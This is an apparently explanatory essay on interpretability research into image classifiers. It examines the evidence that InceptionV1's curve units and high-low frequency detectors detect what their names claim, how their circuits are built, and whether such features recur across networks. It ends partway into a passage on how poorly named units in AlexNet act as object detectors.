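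The ten curve units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each has a preferred orientation, so one might respond to the top of a circle and another to its left side. Olah and colleagues don't use the term "curve detector" for units that respond to whole circles, spirals, S-shapes, straight lines or sharp corners.

### Four separate claims

Cammarata and colleagues thought it fairly easy to show that when one of these units responds strongly, the image contains a curve. They expected more disagreement about four further claims:

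- Causality: the units respond to curves themselves, not to something that often appears with curves.
- Generality: they respond to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture.
- Purity: they have no meaningful second function.
- Family: together, the units cover curves in every orientation.

Generality is the closest to a claim about the hit rate, but it describes which kinds of curve can activate a unit, not what share of the curves in ordinary photographs do.

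Whether a unit is pure depends on what counts as a second function. Olah and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to dogs' heads facing either left or right is not polysemantic, because both cases are dogs' heads. Similarly, Cammarata and colleagues regard the curve units' weak responses to straight edges and angles as a natural extension of the way the network detects curves. That is reasonable for shapes that resemble a very shallow or broken curve, but it means that weak responses to related shapes can never count against purity.

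### Optimized images

When the researchers optimized images to activate the curve units as strongly as possible, they always got curves. They treat this as evidence that the curves themselves cause the units to activate, since the curves appeared without the clocks or plates that often accompany them in photographs.

They also added a diversity term, which pushes the optimized images to differ from one another and had earlier revealed the preference of unit 143 in mixed4a for fur. The curve detectors' images still showed curves. A unit that responded about equally to two kinds of thing would probably have produced images of both, so this result also supports purity. It can't rule out a second function that produces only weak responses, because the procedure searches for strong ones. As with other optimized images, these may not activate a unit in the same way as photographs do.

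The images had two details that the word "curve" leaves out: short lines at right angles to the curve, and bright, opposite colours on either side of it. The researchers take the colours to mean that the units prefer a change of colour at the boundary. If so, calling the units general can only mean that the particular colours matter little, since the contrast between them still makes a difference.

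### How unit 3b:379 responds to photographs

In their tests on photographs, Cammarata and colleagues focused on one unit, 3b:379, because some of the experiments took a lot of manual work. They expected the main results to hold for the other curve units in the layer.

Before ReLU, the unit's responses to patches of ImageNet photographs the size of its receptive field averaged about −200, and only 11% were positive. The values before ReLU also show how close an inactive unit came to responding. Among the positive values, frequency fell exponentially with strength, so each equal increase in strength made a response rarer by the same factor.

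The researchers then took random samples of patches at every level of activation, which avoids the problem of looking only at the top images.

| Value before ReLU | What the patches tended to show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the optimized image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arc, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
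| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation |

In the bottom row, curves facing the wrong way push the unit's value well below zero. A unit that ignored these curves would give them values similar to those for a blank wall.

### Tracing a response to the layer before

Clocks appear in many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly, so the top images alone can't rule out that it is a clock detector. Even a sample from every activation level doesn't show which part of a patch caused the response.

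To find the cause, the researchers used attribution, which divides a unit's response among its inputs. Because the unit's value before ReLU is a weighted sum plus a constant, the contribution of each unit in layer 3a, at each position, is

contribution = activation × weight

The researchers took the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, and optimized an image to activate the 3a units in those proportions. This produced a kind of line drawing of whatever had raised or lowered the response. They made drawings for patches at different activation levels, and the drawings showed curves in the patches that had activated the unit. The researchers take this as evidence that the unit was responding to the curves and not to something that happened to appear with them.

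The contributions this method gives are approximate. Olah and colleagues mention that the network calculates its curve units in two steps with a ReLU between them, and that multiplying the two sets of weights together ignores this ReLU.

The other weakness is that the drawing may look more like a curve than the patch does. The strongest weights leading into a curve unit lie along a curve. If a patch produces scattered activity in 3a, multiplying it by those weights will keep the activity that lies along the curve and discard much of the rest. This hardly matters for a clock with a clear rim, but if people see no curve in a patch, the drawing isn't independent evidence that there is one.

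### Sorting more than 800 images by hand

Cammarata also sorted over 800 images himself without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. He used four groups:

- Curve: a curve in roughly the preferred orientation, crossing most of the image.
- Imperfect curve: a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in the middle.
- Opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.
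- Unrelated: no curve.

The researchers divided the activation range into intervals of 100 and drew the same number of images at random from each. Otherwise, nearly all the images would have come from the lower end of the range, where most images fall.

The labelled groups separated clearly by activation, and nearly all the images with strong activations were curves. Cammarata couldn't see the activations, so they could not directly influence his decisions about borderline cases. But he was the only judge and knew what result the researchers hoped to find, and strongly activating images are often easy to recognize.

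Many images that activated the unit fell into neither curve group. The researchers made attribution drawings for these images and found that many seemed to contain subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. He had looked at so many curves that he had begun to see afterimages, which made it hard to tell whether a faint curve was really there. The researchers concluded that the unit seems to be a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases.

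### Strong responses are rare

Sampling equal numbers of images from each activation interval misrepresents how the unit usually behaves, because strong responses are extremely rare. When the researchers weighted the labels by how often each level of activation occurs, the strong responses became too few to see on the graph. Most of the images labelled as curves were then ones the unit had responded to only weakly or not at all.

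As a made-up example, suppose the unit responds strongly to 1,000 of 100,000 patches, and 950 of those show curves. If a person labels 2% of the other 99,000 as curves, that adds 1,980 curve patches. The measured hit rate for strong responses is then 950 out of 2,930, or 32%. If all 1,980 of those labels are mistakes, the true hit rate is 100%. A small rate of labelling errors among the weak responses can therefore greatly change the measured hit rate, which is why Cammarata and colleagues chose not to report a curve of precision against hit rate.

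They questioned instead whether every response should count equally. A unit that barely responds adds little to the sums in the next layer, so they weighted each level of activation by its strength as well as its frequency. This gives its contribution to the unit's average output. If p(a) is the probability of activation a, and c(a) is the share of images at that level labelled as curves or imperfect curves, then

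share due to curves = Σ a · p(a) · c(a) / Σ a · p(a)

where the sums run over all positive activations. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The figure is a kind of precision in which stronger responses count for more. A test that used only the strongest images would have given the same unit a score near 100%.

The weighting favours strong responses less than one might expect. The table shows the effect it would have if the positive activations followed an exponential curve exactly.

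| Strength of response | Share of all positive responses | Share of total output |
|---|---|---|
| Above the average | 37% | 74% |
| More than 2 times the average | 14% | 41% |
| More than 3 times the average | 5% | 20% |
| More than 5 times the average | 0.7% | 4% |

Responses more than five times as strong as the average would contribute only 4% of the total output, so the 55% must include many moderate responses. This supports the view that the unit is a curve detector, because a collection of striking top images would be most misleading about moderate responses.

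Average output is also only one measure of importance. The researchers point out that later steps such as max pooling pass on only the largest value in a neighbourhood, which would give strong responses more influence than this calculation does.

### What the other 45% might be

Cammarata and colleagues suggest that the remaining output comes from curves the labelling missed and from noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. Neither explanation is established. The main evidence for missed curves comes from the attribution drawings, which tend to make ambiguous activity look curved. A better test would have several people sort the same images without seeing the drawings, then check how often they disagree and whether they find the missing curves.

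Straight edges are another likely source of responses to images in the "unrelated" group, because the unit responds to some edges and an image with an edge but no curve belongs in that group. In that case the label would be correct, and the unit would be working normally but responding to a broader set of shapes than its name suggests.

Olah and colleagues concede that the evidence doesn't fully exclude a second function, though they argue that anything else that activates these units must be rare or produce weaker responses. Since weak responses are so common, a second function that produced only weak ones could still account for a noticeable part of the total output. The 55% is good evidence that 3b:379 responds mainly to curves, but it leaves too much unexplained to show that the unit responds only to curves.

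### Rotating photographs

To test the claim that the curve units form a family, the researchers took photographs that activated one unit, rotated them and recorded the responses of all the units. As a photograph turned away from a unit's preferred orientation, that unit's response fell along a roughly bell-shaped curve, and the unit that preferred the next orientation began to respond.

Rotating a clock in this test doesn't change its colours or materials, so a unit that detected clocks in any position should have kept responding. Another unit responds instead, which suggests that the two respond to the same kind of shape in different orientations. But because the test starts with photographs that activate a curve unit strongly, it can't reveal a second kind of image that activates the unit only weakly.

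Graphs like these, called tuning curves, are a standard tool in neuroscience. Olah and colleagues thank Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about their failure to use tuning curves and the importance of looking at whole families of units.

### Drawing the curves

Photographs don't come with measurements of the curves they contain, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves. They varied the orientation and radius in small steps and recorded each unit's response to every combination.

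Experiments on the visual cortex inspired this method. In *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4*, Tang, Song and colleagues (2020) found small patches of V4, an area of the macaque visual cortex, where cells respond more to curved outlines than to straight ones. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) had already tested units in an image classifier as if they were recording from brain cells. Many of the units responded selectively to the curvature of a boundary wherever it appeared in the image, and some were almost as selective as the clearest examples in V4. The 2018 study is independent evidence that sensitivity to curvature is common in such networks.

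The best drawings activated a curve unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for ImageNet, and they had about the same orientation and curvature as the unit's optimized image. The unit's responses have a much longer tail than a normal distribution, in which a value that extreme would practically never occur. For a unit that is active 11% of the time, with exponentially distributed activations, roughly two patches in a million would reach that level (if the standard deviations refer to values after ReLU). So the drawings activate the unit far more strongly than ordinary photographs usually do, but a large enough collection of photographs might contain some that match them.

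The response to drawn curves is the study's strongest evidence for causality. A drawn arc activates the unit more than almost any photograph, even though it has none of the clock faces, fur or backgrounds that usually accompany curves. Adding colour or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports generality. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later used drawn curves to compare the units with a set they had built by hand, and the two sets behaved similarly.

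The units respond to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter, so the strong responses form a triangle on a chart of orientation against curvature. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the drawings, since a tight arc turns through many directions along its length and part of it is likely to match what the unit responds to. At the extremes, a circle contains curves in every orientation and a straight line contains none.

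### Edges and angles

Curve units respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and somewhat to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. A straight edge can be seen as part of a circle with an infinite radius. The response to straight edges raised the possibility that the units respond to any shape with the right orientation.

The researchers used angles as a test case, since an angle can point the same way as a curve without being round. An angle activated a unit when either of its sides lined up with the direction of the unit's preferred curve. The response was strongest when the angle as a whole most resembled that curve. The researchers then drew a series of shapes that changed gradually from angles into smooth arcs, and the strongest response increased at every step towards the arc.

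So the units respond to roundness as well as direction, but they don't distinguish sharply between curves and other shapes. The researchers didn't test every alternative because, as they acknowledge, nobody can systematically draw all possible shapes. Angles were a sensible choice because they are among the shapes most similar to curves.

### Tiny changes with large effects

The charts also showed a serious weakness in the detectors. Within the triangle, strong responses formed thin wisps instead of a smooth area. A barely visible difference in orientation or radius between neighbouring drawings could change the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues describe the units as fragile and report the same problem in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer.

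The drawings varied in only two ways, but an image can change in as many ways as it has pixels. The researchers therefore expect that a deliberate search would find even smaller changes with larger effects. The detectors generalize to curves on average, but not to every curve that looks suitable to a person.

The fragility could also explain why some images labelled as curves hardly activated 3b:379. Cammarata and colleagues attribute these cases partly to labelling error. But if an almost invisible change can remove much of a response, the label could be right and the unit could have failed to respond to a real curve. Testing small variations of those images would help to separate the two explanations. If the activation rose sharply after a tiny shift, the failure would be in the unit rather than the label.

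### Perpendicular lines

The short lines in the optimized images point to another property, which Cammarata and colleagues call combing. Curve units respond somewhat more strongly when small lines run at right angles to the curve, either inwards or outwards, like the teeth of a comb. They found combing in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained on Places. They also cite weak evidence from biology. When another team optimized an image for a cell in a macaque's V4, one of the most effective shapes was a circle with lines sticking out of it.

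*Curve Detectors* offers several possible explanations for combing and doesn't settle on one. Many curves in the modern world, such as spoked wheels and the marked rims of clocks, have lines across them. Combing could help later units detect fur. The lines could also increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings, since curves in other orientations suppress the unit. Or combing could be only a by-product of how the network distinguishes a single strong curve from a repeating texture.

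Two of the researchers' observations favour explaining combing as a by-product or an effect of contrast. Units that detect straight lines also show combing, which wheels and clocks don't obviously explain. Combing also appears in networks trained on Places, where fur seems unlikely to be the main reason because the categories are scenes rather than dog breeds.

Cammarata and colleagues built a prototype that uses the curve units to trace curves in photographs. It separated curves and lines clearly, but because of combing it also drew unwanted lines at right angles to the edges it was tracing. The researchers think the best established curve-tracing programs would probably do better. Still, the prototype shows that the units carry usable information about curves in ordinary photographs.

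### Gaps in the family

To show all the units of a layer at once, the researchers plotted each unit's response as a distance from the centre of a circle, in the direction of the curve's orientation. Each unit then looks like a petal, and the petals of a complete family should fill the circle. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later used the same kind of plot for a different type of network.

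 It found curve features that together cover all the angles.

The plot for 3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, which counts against the claim that the units together span every orientation. Cammarata and colleagues say that other units in the layer, "double curve" detectors that respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill the gaps. But a response from one of these doesn't show which of the two orientations is present, so the layer covers the full circle only with the help of units that are less selective than the ten curve detectors. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, repeated the test with drawn curves and found that combinations of units fill several of the gaps.

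Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, also repeated the test in *Structuring Sparsity* and proposed a different view of the family. They argue that the layer represents orientation as one continuous loop and that each curve unit picks up only part of it. If so, we would expect gaps because a small number of units are sampling a continuous range, and the number ten isn't special.

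In the two layers before 3b, many curve units respond to curves in their preferred orientation and, more weakly, to curves turned by 180 degrees. Cammarata and colleagues call these weaker responses echoes, and found none in 3b. The account by Fel and colleagues may also explain the echoes in the earlier layers. They divided the loop into components that repeat at different rates as a curve rotates. The largest component accounts for 59% of the variation and repeats only after a full turn. The next accounts for 18% and repeats after half a turn, so it has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. A unit that draws mainly on this second component would respond to both.

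### A curve unit that responds to cups and pans

Layer 4a, which follows 3b, also contains units that respond to curves. Unit 4a:406 appears to detect curves that face upwards, but drawn curves at two other angles also activate it. Judged only by its responses to drawings, it looks like a slightly faulty curve detector.

The photographs that activate the unit show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that the unit is better understood as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. This would explain the extra responses, because the rim of a cup seen at an angle looks like an ellipse, with curves that face in several directions.

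The photographs of clocks were misleading for 3b:379 and the drawings helped correct the impression, whereas the reverse was true for 4a:406. The researchers present 4a:406 as an example of how subjective such descriptions can be, since 4a is where the network moves from abstract shapes to objects and someone has to decide whether "shape" or "object" fits better. Part of that decision can be tested. If 4a:406 detects tilted circles, a complete drawn ellipse should activate it more strongly than any single arc. Testing it on a drawn ellipse that isn't part of a cup or pan would show whether it needs the object.

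## How a curve detector is built, and where else curve detectors appear

To find out how a curve unit computes its value, researchers have to read its weights. Two units could respond alike to every drawn curve but compute their values differently, and one might also respond to something the researchers didn't draw. *Curve Circuits* reads the weights of the ten curve units in 3b, starting from edges and lines in the layers nearest the pixels.

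First-layer weights are easy to read because each one multiplies a pixel. In later layers, each weight multiplies the output of another unit, so interpreting it requires knowing what that unit detects. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides of a talk, Olah therefore works on understanding the units before reading the weights. A wrong label for one unit would distort the reading of every circuit that uses it. Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers, where the curve circuit lies.

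### From edges to early curves

Three ordinary convolutional layers, named conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, come before 3a and 3b. Most units in conv2d0 respond either to a contrast between two colours or to an edge at a particular angle. The edge units are Gabor filters, whose weights form a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the sides. A Gabor filter responds only if light and dark fall on the matching stripes. If they swap places, the weighted sum of its inputs is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. But Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, one the negative of the other, so the other filter in the pair responds to the swapped pattern.

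Some units in conv2d1 have positive weights for both members of a pair. They respond to an edge at a given angle whichever side is dark, and they are less sensitive to the edge's exact position. This layer combines units only at the same position, so it can't join one stretch of an edge to the next.

Units in the next layer, conv2d2, cover 3 by 3 positions, so they can combine edges from neighboring positions. A unit with positive weights for horizontal edges at three positions in a row detects a longer horizontal line. If the preferred angle changes a little from one position to the next, the unit detects a tiny curve. About a quarter of the units in conv2d2 detect lines. *Curve Detectors* describes two other kinds of unit that matter for curves. Some prefer several nested arcs of increasing radius, and the researchers believe these help later curve units respond to curves with a wide range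 of radii. Others respond to a line with smaller lines sticking out of it, and contribute to combing.

By layer 3a, the network has units for single curves. These units resemble the curve units in 3b, except that they have echoes, which are weaker responses to curves rotated by 180 degrees.

### One curve unit and two of its inputs

*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, examines the connection between one early curve unit and one 3b unit with the same orientation. The 3b unit covers 5 by 5 positions in the layer below, so 25 weights link the two. The large positive weights form an arc of the shape the 3b unit prefers, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. An early curve in the right orientation at any point along the arc therefore raises the 3b unit's value.

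An early curve unit with the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same arc. If an early unit's orientation differs slightly from the 3b unit's, its positive weights are often strongest at whichever end of the arc it fits best.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the negative weights do. Suppose the 3b unit prefers the top of a circle, and its arc passes through five of the 25 positions. At each of these, the aligned early unit has a weight of 1 and the opposing one a weight of −1. An early unit outputs 1.0 for a curve in its preferred orientation, 0.3 for the same curve turned by 180 degrees and 0.4 for a straight edge. The bottom of a circle bends away from the arc, so it overlaps only three of the five positions. A straight edge also overlaps three.

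| Image | Positions on the arc | Aligned early unit | Opposing early unit | Value before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a circle | 5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 5 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 3.5 |
| Bottom of a circle | 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3 × (0.3 − 1.0) = −2.1 |
| Straight horizontal edge | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0 |

ReLU turns −2.1 into zero, so the 3b unit has no echo even though both of its inputs do. With the positive weights alone, the bottom of a circle would have produced 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, nearly a fifth of the response to the top. The negative value also fits what Cammarata and colleagues saw in photographs, where curves facing the wrong way pushed 3b:379 furthest below zero. The result for the straight edge fits less well. Real curve units respond somewhat to edges, probably because line units also feed into them.

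The 25 weights are approximate because they leave out the ReLU between the calculation's two steps. All 30 curve-related units in 3b are in the same one of the layer's four parallel branches, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed's summary of a 2021 article by Voss and colleagues. Voss and colleagues suspect that a feedback loop during training groups such units together.

The weights also help test the claim of purity, because a unit with a second function should have large weights from inputs unrelated to curves. Olah and colleagues found no sign of these, but they acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. A 3b unit has 25 weights for every unit in 3a, thousands in all, and small contributions can add up. The circuit therefore explains why curves produce strong responses better than it explains the 45% of 3b:379's output that the hand labelling did not account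 for.

### Why perpendicular lines might help

The circuit may explain combing, the extra response to short lines at right angles to a curve. A curve unit has to distinguish a single strong curve from a texture of many parallel lines, so parallel lines beside the curve should lower the unit's value, though perhaps only up to a limit. *Curve Detectors* proposes that this happens indirectly, with units for perpendicular lines raising the curve unit's value and parallel lines suppressing those units. Because ReLU keeps those units' outputs from falling below zero, parallel lines can remove the increase but can't lower the curve unit's value any further by this route.

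The proposal has some support from the layers below, where edge units in conv2d1 have negative weights from perpendicular lines in conv2d0. The researchers also think editing the circuit could remove combing. If the edited unit stopped responding to perpendicular lines and became worse at ignoring repeating textures, the proposal would look much stronger.

### The same weights, rotated

The weights of the other curve units follow the same pattern, turned to match each unit's orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance. In mathematics, a function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in some set,

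f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve units, x is an image, g is a rotation by some number of tenths of a turn, and f(x) is the list of the ten units' activations at one position. Rotating the image around that position should then move the activations along the list. The equation holds only approximately for these units, because their orientations are unevenly spaced and leave gaps.

The weights have a matching symmetry. If T rotates a unit into another member of its family, then

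W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

provided that the grid of weights turns too. To illustrate this, the researchers took four curve units at right angles to one another and the four early curve units with the same orientations. Each early unit excites the later unit that shares its orientation and inhibits the one that faces the opposite way. There are 16 pairs of units with 25 weights each, or 400 weights. If the symmetry were exact, the four grids for one later unit would determine the other twelve, so 100 weights would be enough. The researchers chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, and the rest of the family is less tidy.

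Equivariance makes the reading of the weights more convincing. Anyone who looks at enough grids of weights will eventually find one that resembles an arc, but the same arc is much less likely to appear by chance in unit after unit, each time at the angle that the unit's behaviour predicts. InceptionV1's design does not force this pattern, because a convolutional network reuses each filter at every position but has to learn a separate filter for each orientation.

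*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why such symmetries emerge in training. It proves that if a network's overall function is equivariant, some choice of weights gives the same function with every layer equivariant too. The proof assumes that the weights are identifiable, which roughly means that the function a network computes determines its weights. The explanation fits mirror images well, since a dog has the same label whichever way it faces. It fits rotation less well, because training on upright photographs doesn't require a classifier to treat upside-down ones the same way. The curve family may have a simpler origin, since the outlines of objects curve in every direction even in upright photographs.

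Mirrored pairs become common in the middle layers, where rotated families are rarer. In one InceptionV1 circuit, separate units detect left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads over three layers, and the two pathways inhibit each other. A later unit combines them and responds to both. Olah reports that removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This was a prediction from the circuit that could easily have failed. *Zoom In* recommends such edits to make claims about circuits falsifiable.

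Curve units also contribute to larger shapes. A circle unit has positive weights for each curve unit on the side of the circle where that curve belongs. This arrangement recurs at several sizes, with small curve units feeding a small circle unit in 3a and the curve units of 3b feeding a large one in 4a. The 3b units also feed units for spirals and three-dimensional shapes. This is evidence that the 3b units detect curves rather than particular objects such as clocks, since a clock detector would be of little use for detecting spirals.

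Olah and colleagues also trained a network that had to be equivariant. Its design loosely followed InceptionV1, but half of the network was built so that each feature came in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor, which they attribute to a lack of tuning. In the layer corresponding to 3b, they found families for curves, object boundaries, small bumps and parted fur, all of which also occur in InceptionV1. Because the design guaranteed that there would be families, the informative result is that the network again learned one for curves.

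### Setting the weights by hand

If the description of the circuit is right, researchers should be able to build curve detectors from it without training. Olah attempted this, and Cammarata extended the work for *Curve Circuits*. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending in a family of curve detectors. The researchers based the weights on their understanding of the algorithm and did not copy them from InceptionV1.

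The computation takes around 50,000 parameters, far too many to practically choose one at a time. Symmetry makes the task manageable because a program can rotate the weights for one orientation to produce the others.

The researchers compared the two networks by drawing curves with a range of radii and orientations and recording how both sets of units responded. Across that range, the general pattern of the hand-built units' responses roughly matched that of the trained units, but the test doesn't show that the two sets would give the same value for any particular image.

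InceptionV1's curve units still respond when a curve's colour or texture changes. The hand-built ones are less robust to such changes, which is the reconstruction's main shortcoming. It reproduces the family of orientations and the claimed generality across radii, but leaves out much of what makes curves difficult to detect in photographs. A network built from the researchers' understanding also can't include the small weights whose purpose they don't know.

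Even so, the test can expose a missing step in an explanation that sounds complete, which neither behaviour nor a reading of the weights can do. A network built from an incomplete explanation would fail to detect curves. This one worked, so edges, lines and early curves, combined as described, are enough to produce a family of units with roughly the right responses to drawn curves.

That doesn't prove that InceptionV1's units work only in this way, since different computations can give similar results on the same drawings. The comparison is also weak evidence that the units respond only to curves. If 3b:379 also responded to some texture, plain drawn curves would never trigger that response, and the two networks would appear to agree. Only a comparison on ordinary photographs could measure how much of the unit's output the known circuit accounts for.

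### Curve detectors in other networks

All of this evidence comes from a single trained network. Olah and colleagues claim more broadly that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they call universality. In *Zoom In*, they show curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet, as well as InceptionV1. They also report some of the same low-level features in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places and, repeatedly, in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet.

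They call this evidence anecdotal and explain that they had not yet put enough work into comparing networks. They say better evidence would require examining a feature closely in each network and then showing that the same weights connect it to features in earlier layers. Finding correlated units in two networks isn't enough, because one might detect fur and the other dogs' bodies.

The OpenAI researchers had planned to publish such a comparison as the third of three articles on the curve family, according to *Curve Detectors*. The first two, on behaviour and circuits, appeared in 2020 and 2021. In March 2026, Distill's list of the series had nine articles and still introduced *Curve Detectors* as the first of three, but it did not include the comparison. The claim that every vision model the team explored in detail contains curve detectors therefore rests on examples, with no published count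 of the units in each network or measurements of how closely they match.

Other groups have supplied some of the missing evidence. Pospisil and colleagues found curvature-selective units, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports curve features in a vision transformer. The second result matters more for universality. Vision transformers don't pass images through a stack of convolutional layers, so curve detectors are less likely to be a product of one kind of architecture. Neither study compared the circuits that produce the features.

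Nearly all of these networks learned from photographs, mostly the same ones. Olah notes that networks trained to play Atari games seem largely not to learn features with a recognizable meaning. The features these networks share may therefore depend on the images they were trained on.

### Detectors for changes in detail

Researchers came across the high-low frequency detectors in 3a while going through the layer unit by unit. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these units, which respond when one side of their receptive field has fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred. Each has a preferred direction. These detectors are harder to dismiss than curve detectors as something researchers found because they expected to, since curves are an obvious thing to look for.

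The top images for one of them, 3a:136, include the mesh of a microphone and the head feathers of a hummingbird, both in front of blurred backgrounds. But the unit also responds to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, where the texture changes but the focus doesn't. As with the curve units, the researchers made drawings to test their description. They put a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the direction and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of directions, and together the units covered the full circle.

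The weights suggest that the network builds these units by placing directionless inputs on opposite sides rather than, for example, by combining earlier units that already had a direction. Most of the inputs to 3a:110 from conv2d2 fall into two groups. One group has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and the other has the reverse. The same two groups supply all the high-low frequency units, in different spatial arrangements.

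To check this, the researchers factorized the weights, a procedure that approximates a large table of weights as a few groups of inputs, each with its own spatial pattern. They optimized an image for each of the two groups, and one image showed fine texture while the other showed coarse texture. In tests on drawings with a single frequency, the groups' responses depended on the frequency and little on the angle. The two spatial patterns are nearly mirror opposites, so in an evenly detailed image, the fine-texture group raises the unit's value on one side and lowers it by about the same amount on the other, and the unit stays inactive.

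The next layer uses these units mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units in 3b with the largest weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. One of these, 3b:345, detects vertical boundaries. It responds to a change in detail across a vertical line regardless of which side is blurred, and also uses edges and colour contrast.

The researchers then found similar units in other networks at nearly the same relative depth, meaning the layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

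| Network | Layer with high-low frequency detectors | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | About 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | About 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | About 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | About 29% |

All the matches are single units, and each network has its own family covering every direction. An AlexNet trained on Places also has candidates for three of the directions.

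*High-Low Frequency Detectors* also comes closer to the test of universality that *Zoom In* proposed than any of the work on curves does, because it compares circuits as well as units. The researchers factorized the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and in each network one group of inputs detected fine texture and the other coarse texture. InceptionV1 squeezes its inputs through a small number of channels before this layer, which could have produced two neat groups by itself, but similar groups appeared in networks without that step.

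The number of groups means little, because the researchers set the procedure to return the two strongest. The two groups had the same content in every network, which is more informative, but the researchers judged this from optimized images and did not report repeating the frequency drawings for the other networks. Three networks are also a small sample, and all three learned from photographs, which very often show a sharp subject in front of a blurred background.

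### Curves in the visual cortex

A more distant comparison is with the macaque brain, where researchers knew of curvature-tuned cells in area V4 before anyone found curve detectors in InceptionV1. These cells, including one that shows something like combing, resemble curve units only in what they respond to, which doesn't show that the brain builds its curve detectors in the same way.

Models of the brain describe several ways that cells could come to detect curves. In some, cells in area V2 signal curvature by responding to a line only if it ends or bends within their receptive field, and V4 cells then respond to curves at particular places on an outline. Citti and Liontou (2026), in *Curvature Sensitive Cells in the Modular Structure of the Visual Cortex*, instead model curvature-sensitive cells in the primary visual cortex, an earlier area, with receptive profiles like Gabor filters. Their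 model includes horizontal connections between cells of the same area, which InceptionV1 lacks because its units receive input only from earlier layers. The first stage may therefore be much the same in brains and networks, while the steps from edges to curves differ.

Curve detectors are also a weak test of whether artificial networks can teach neuroscientists anything, because they already knew about such cells. Olah and colleagues argue that finding a previously unknown feature in a network and then in an animal would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists they spoke to suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Finding these in an animal would be impressive because the researchers had not taken the idea from biology, but it would not show whether brains and networks share a general strategy for vision or have both just learned that things at different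 distances are rarely all in focus at once.

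## How often named units miss or raise false alarms

Even for 3b:379, the curve unit that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely, only 55% of the output came from patches that a person had labelled as curves. Researchers have examined most units named after objects much less closely. Gale and colleagues measured the errors of more than 5,000 units in AlexNet, and then of units that Network Dissection had named in two other networks. They concluded that image classifiers don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

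### Two measures that disagree about the same units

Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million photographs through an AlexNet trained to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They kept only the 721,536 that it classified correctly, so a unit's errors couldn't simply come from photographs that the whole network had misclassified. They sampled 233 units from the last convolutional layer, conv5, and 4,977 from the two layers above it, fc6 and fc7, where every unit takes input from the entire previous layer.

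They began with two measures from earlier studies. Precision was calculated by taking the photographs that activated a unit most strongly and finding the largest share that belonged to a single category. CCMAS, which Morcos and colleagues had used, compares a unit's average activation on its preferred class with its average on the other classes. The table shows the units with the highest CCMAS and the highest precision in each layer, with precision calculated on each unit's top 100 photographs.

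| Unit | Highest in its layer for | CCMAS | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5, unit 78 | CCMAS | 0.75 | 5% |
| conv5, unit 0 | Precision | 0.55 | 77% |
| fc6, unit 582 | CCMAS | 0.93 | 1% |
| fc6, unit 1199 | Precision | 0.92 | 95% |
| fc7, unit 31 | CCMAS | 0.94 | 11% |
| fc7, unit 255 | Precision | 0.90 | 97% |

Across all units, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.38. They can differ this much because many units give zero for most photographs. The average for the other classes is then close to zero, so even a modest average for one class produces a high CCMAS. In an invented example from the same paper, a unit that responds to only one photograph gets a perfect CCMAS of 1. Another invented unit, which responds strongly to everything and slightly more to one class, gets a CCMAS of 0.06, even though the photographs it responds to most strongly all come from that class.

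A unit can have a high CCMAS for more than one class. In fc7, the index averaged 0.848 for a unit's top class and 0.831 for the runner-up. Unit 0 in that layer scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans are the most common class among the photographs that activate it most strongly, at 14%. Morcos and colleagues' finding that high-CCMAS units matter little to overall accuracy may therefore not apply to units that people have named from their top images.

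### A butterfly unit that misses most butterflies

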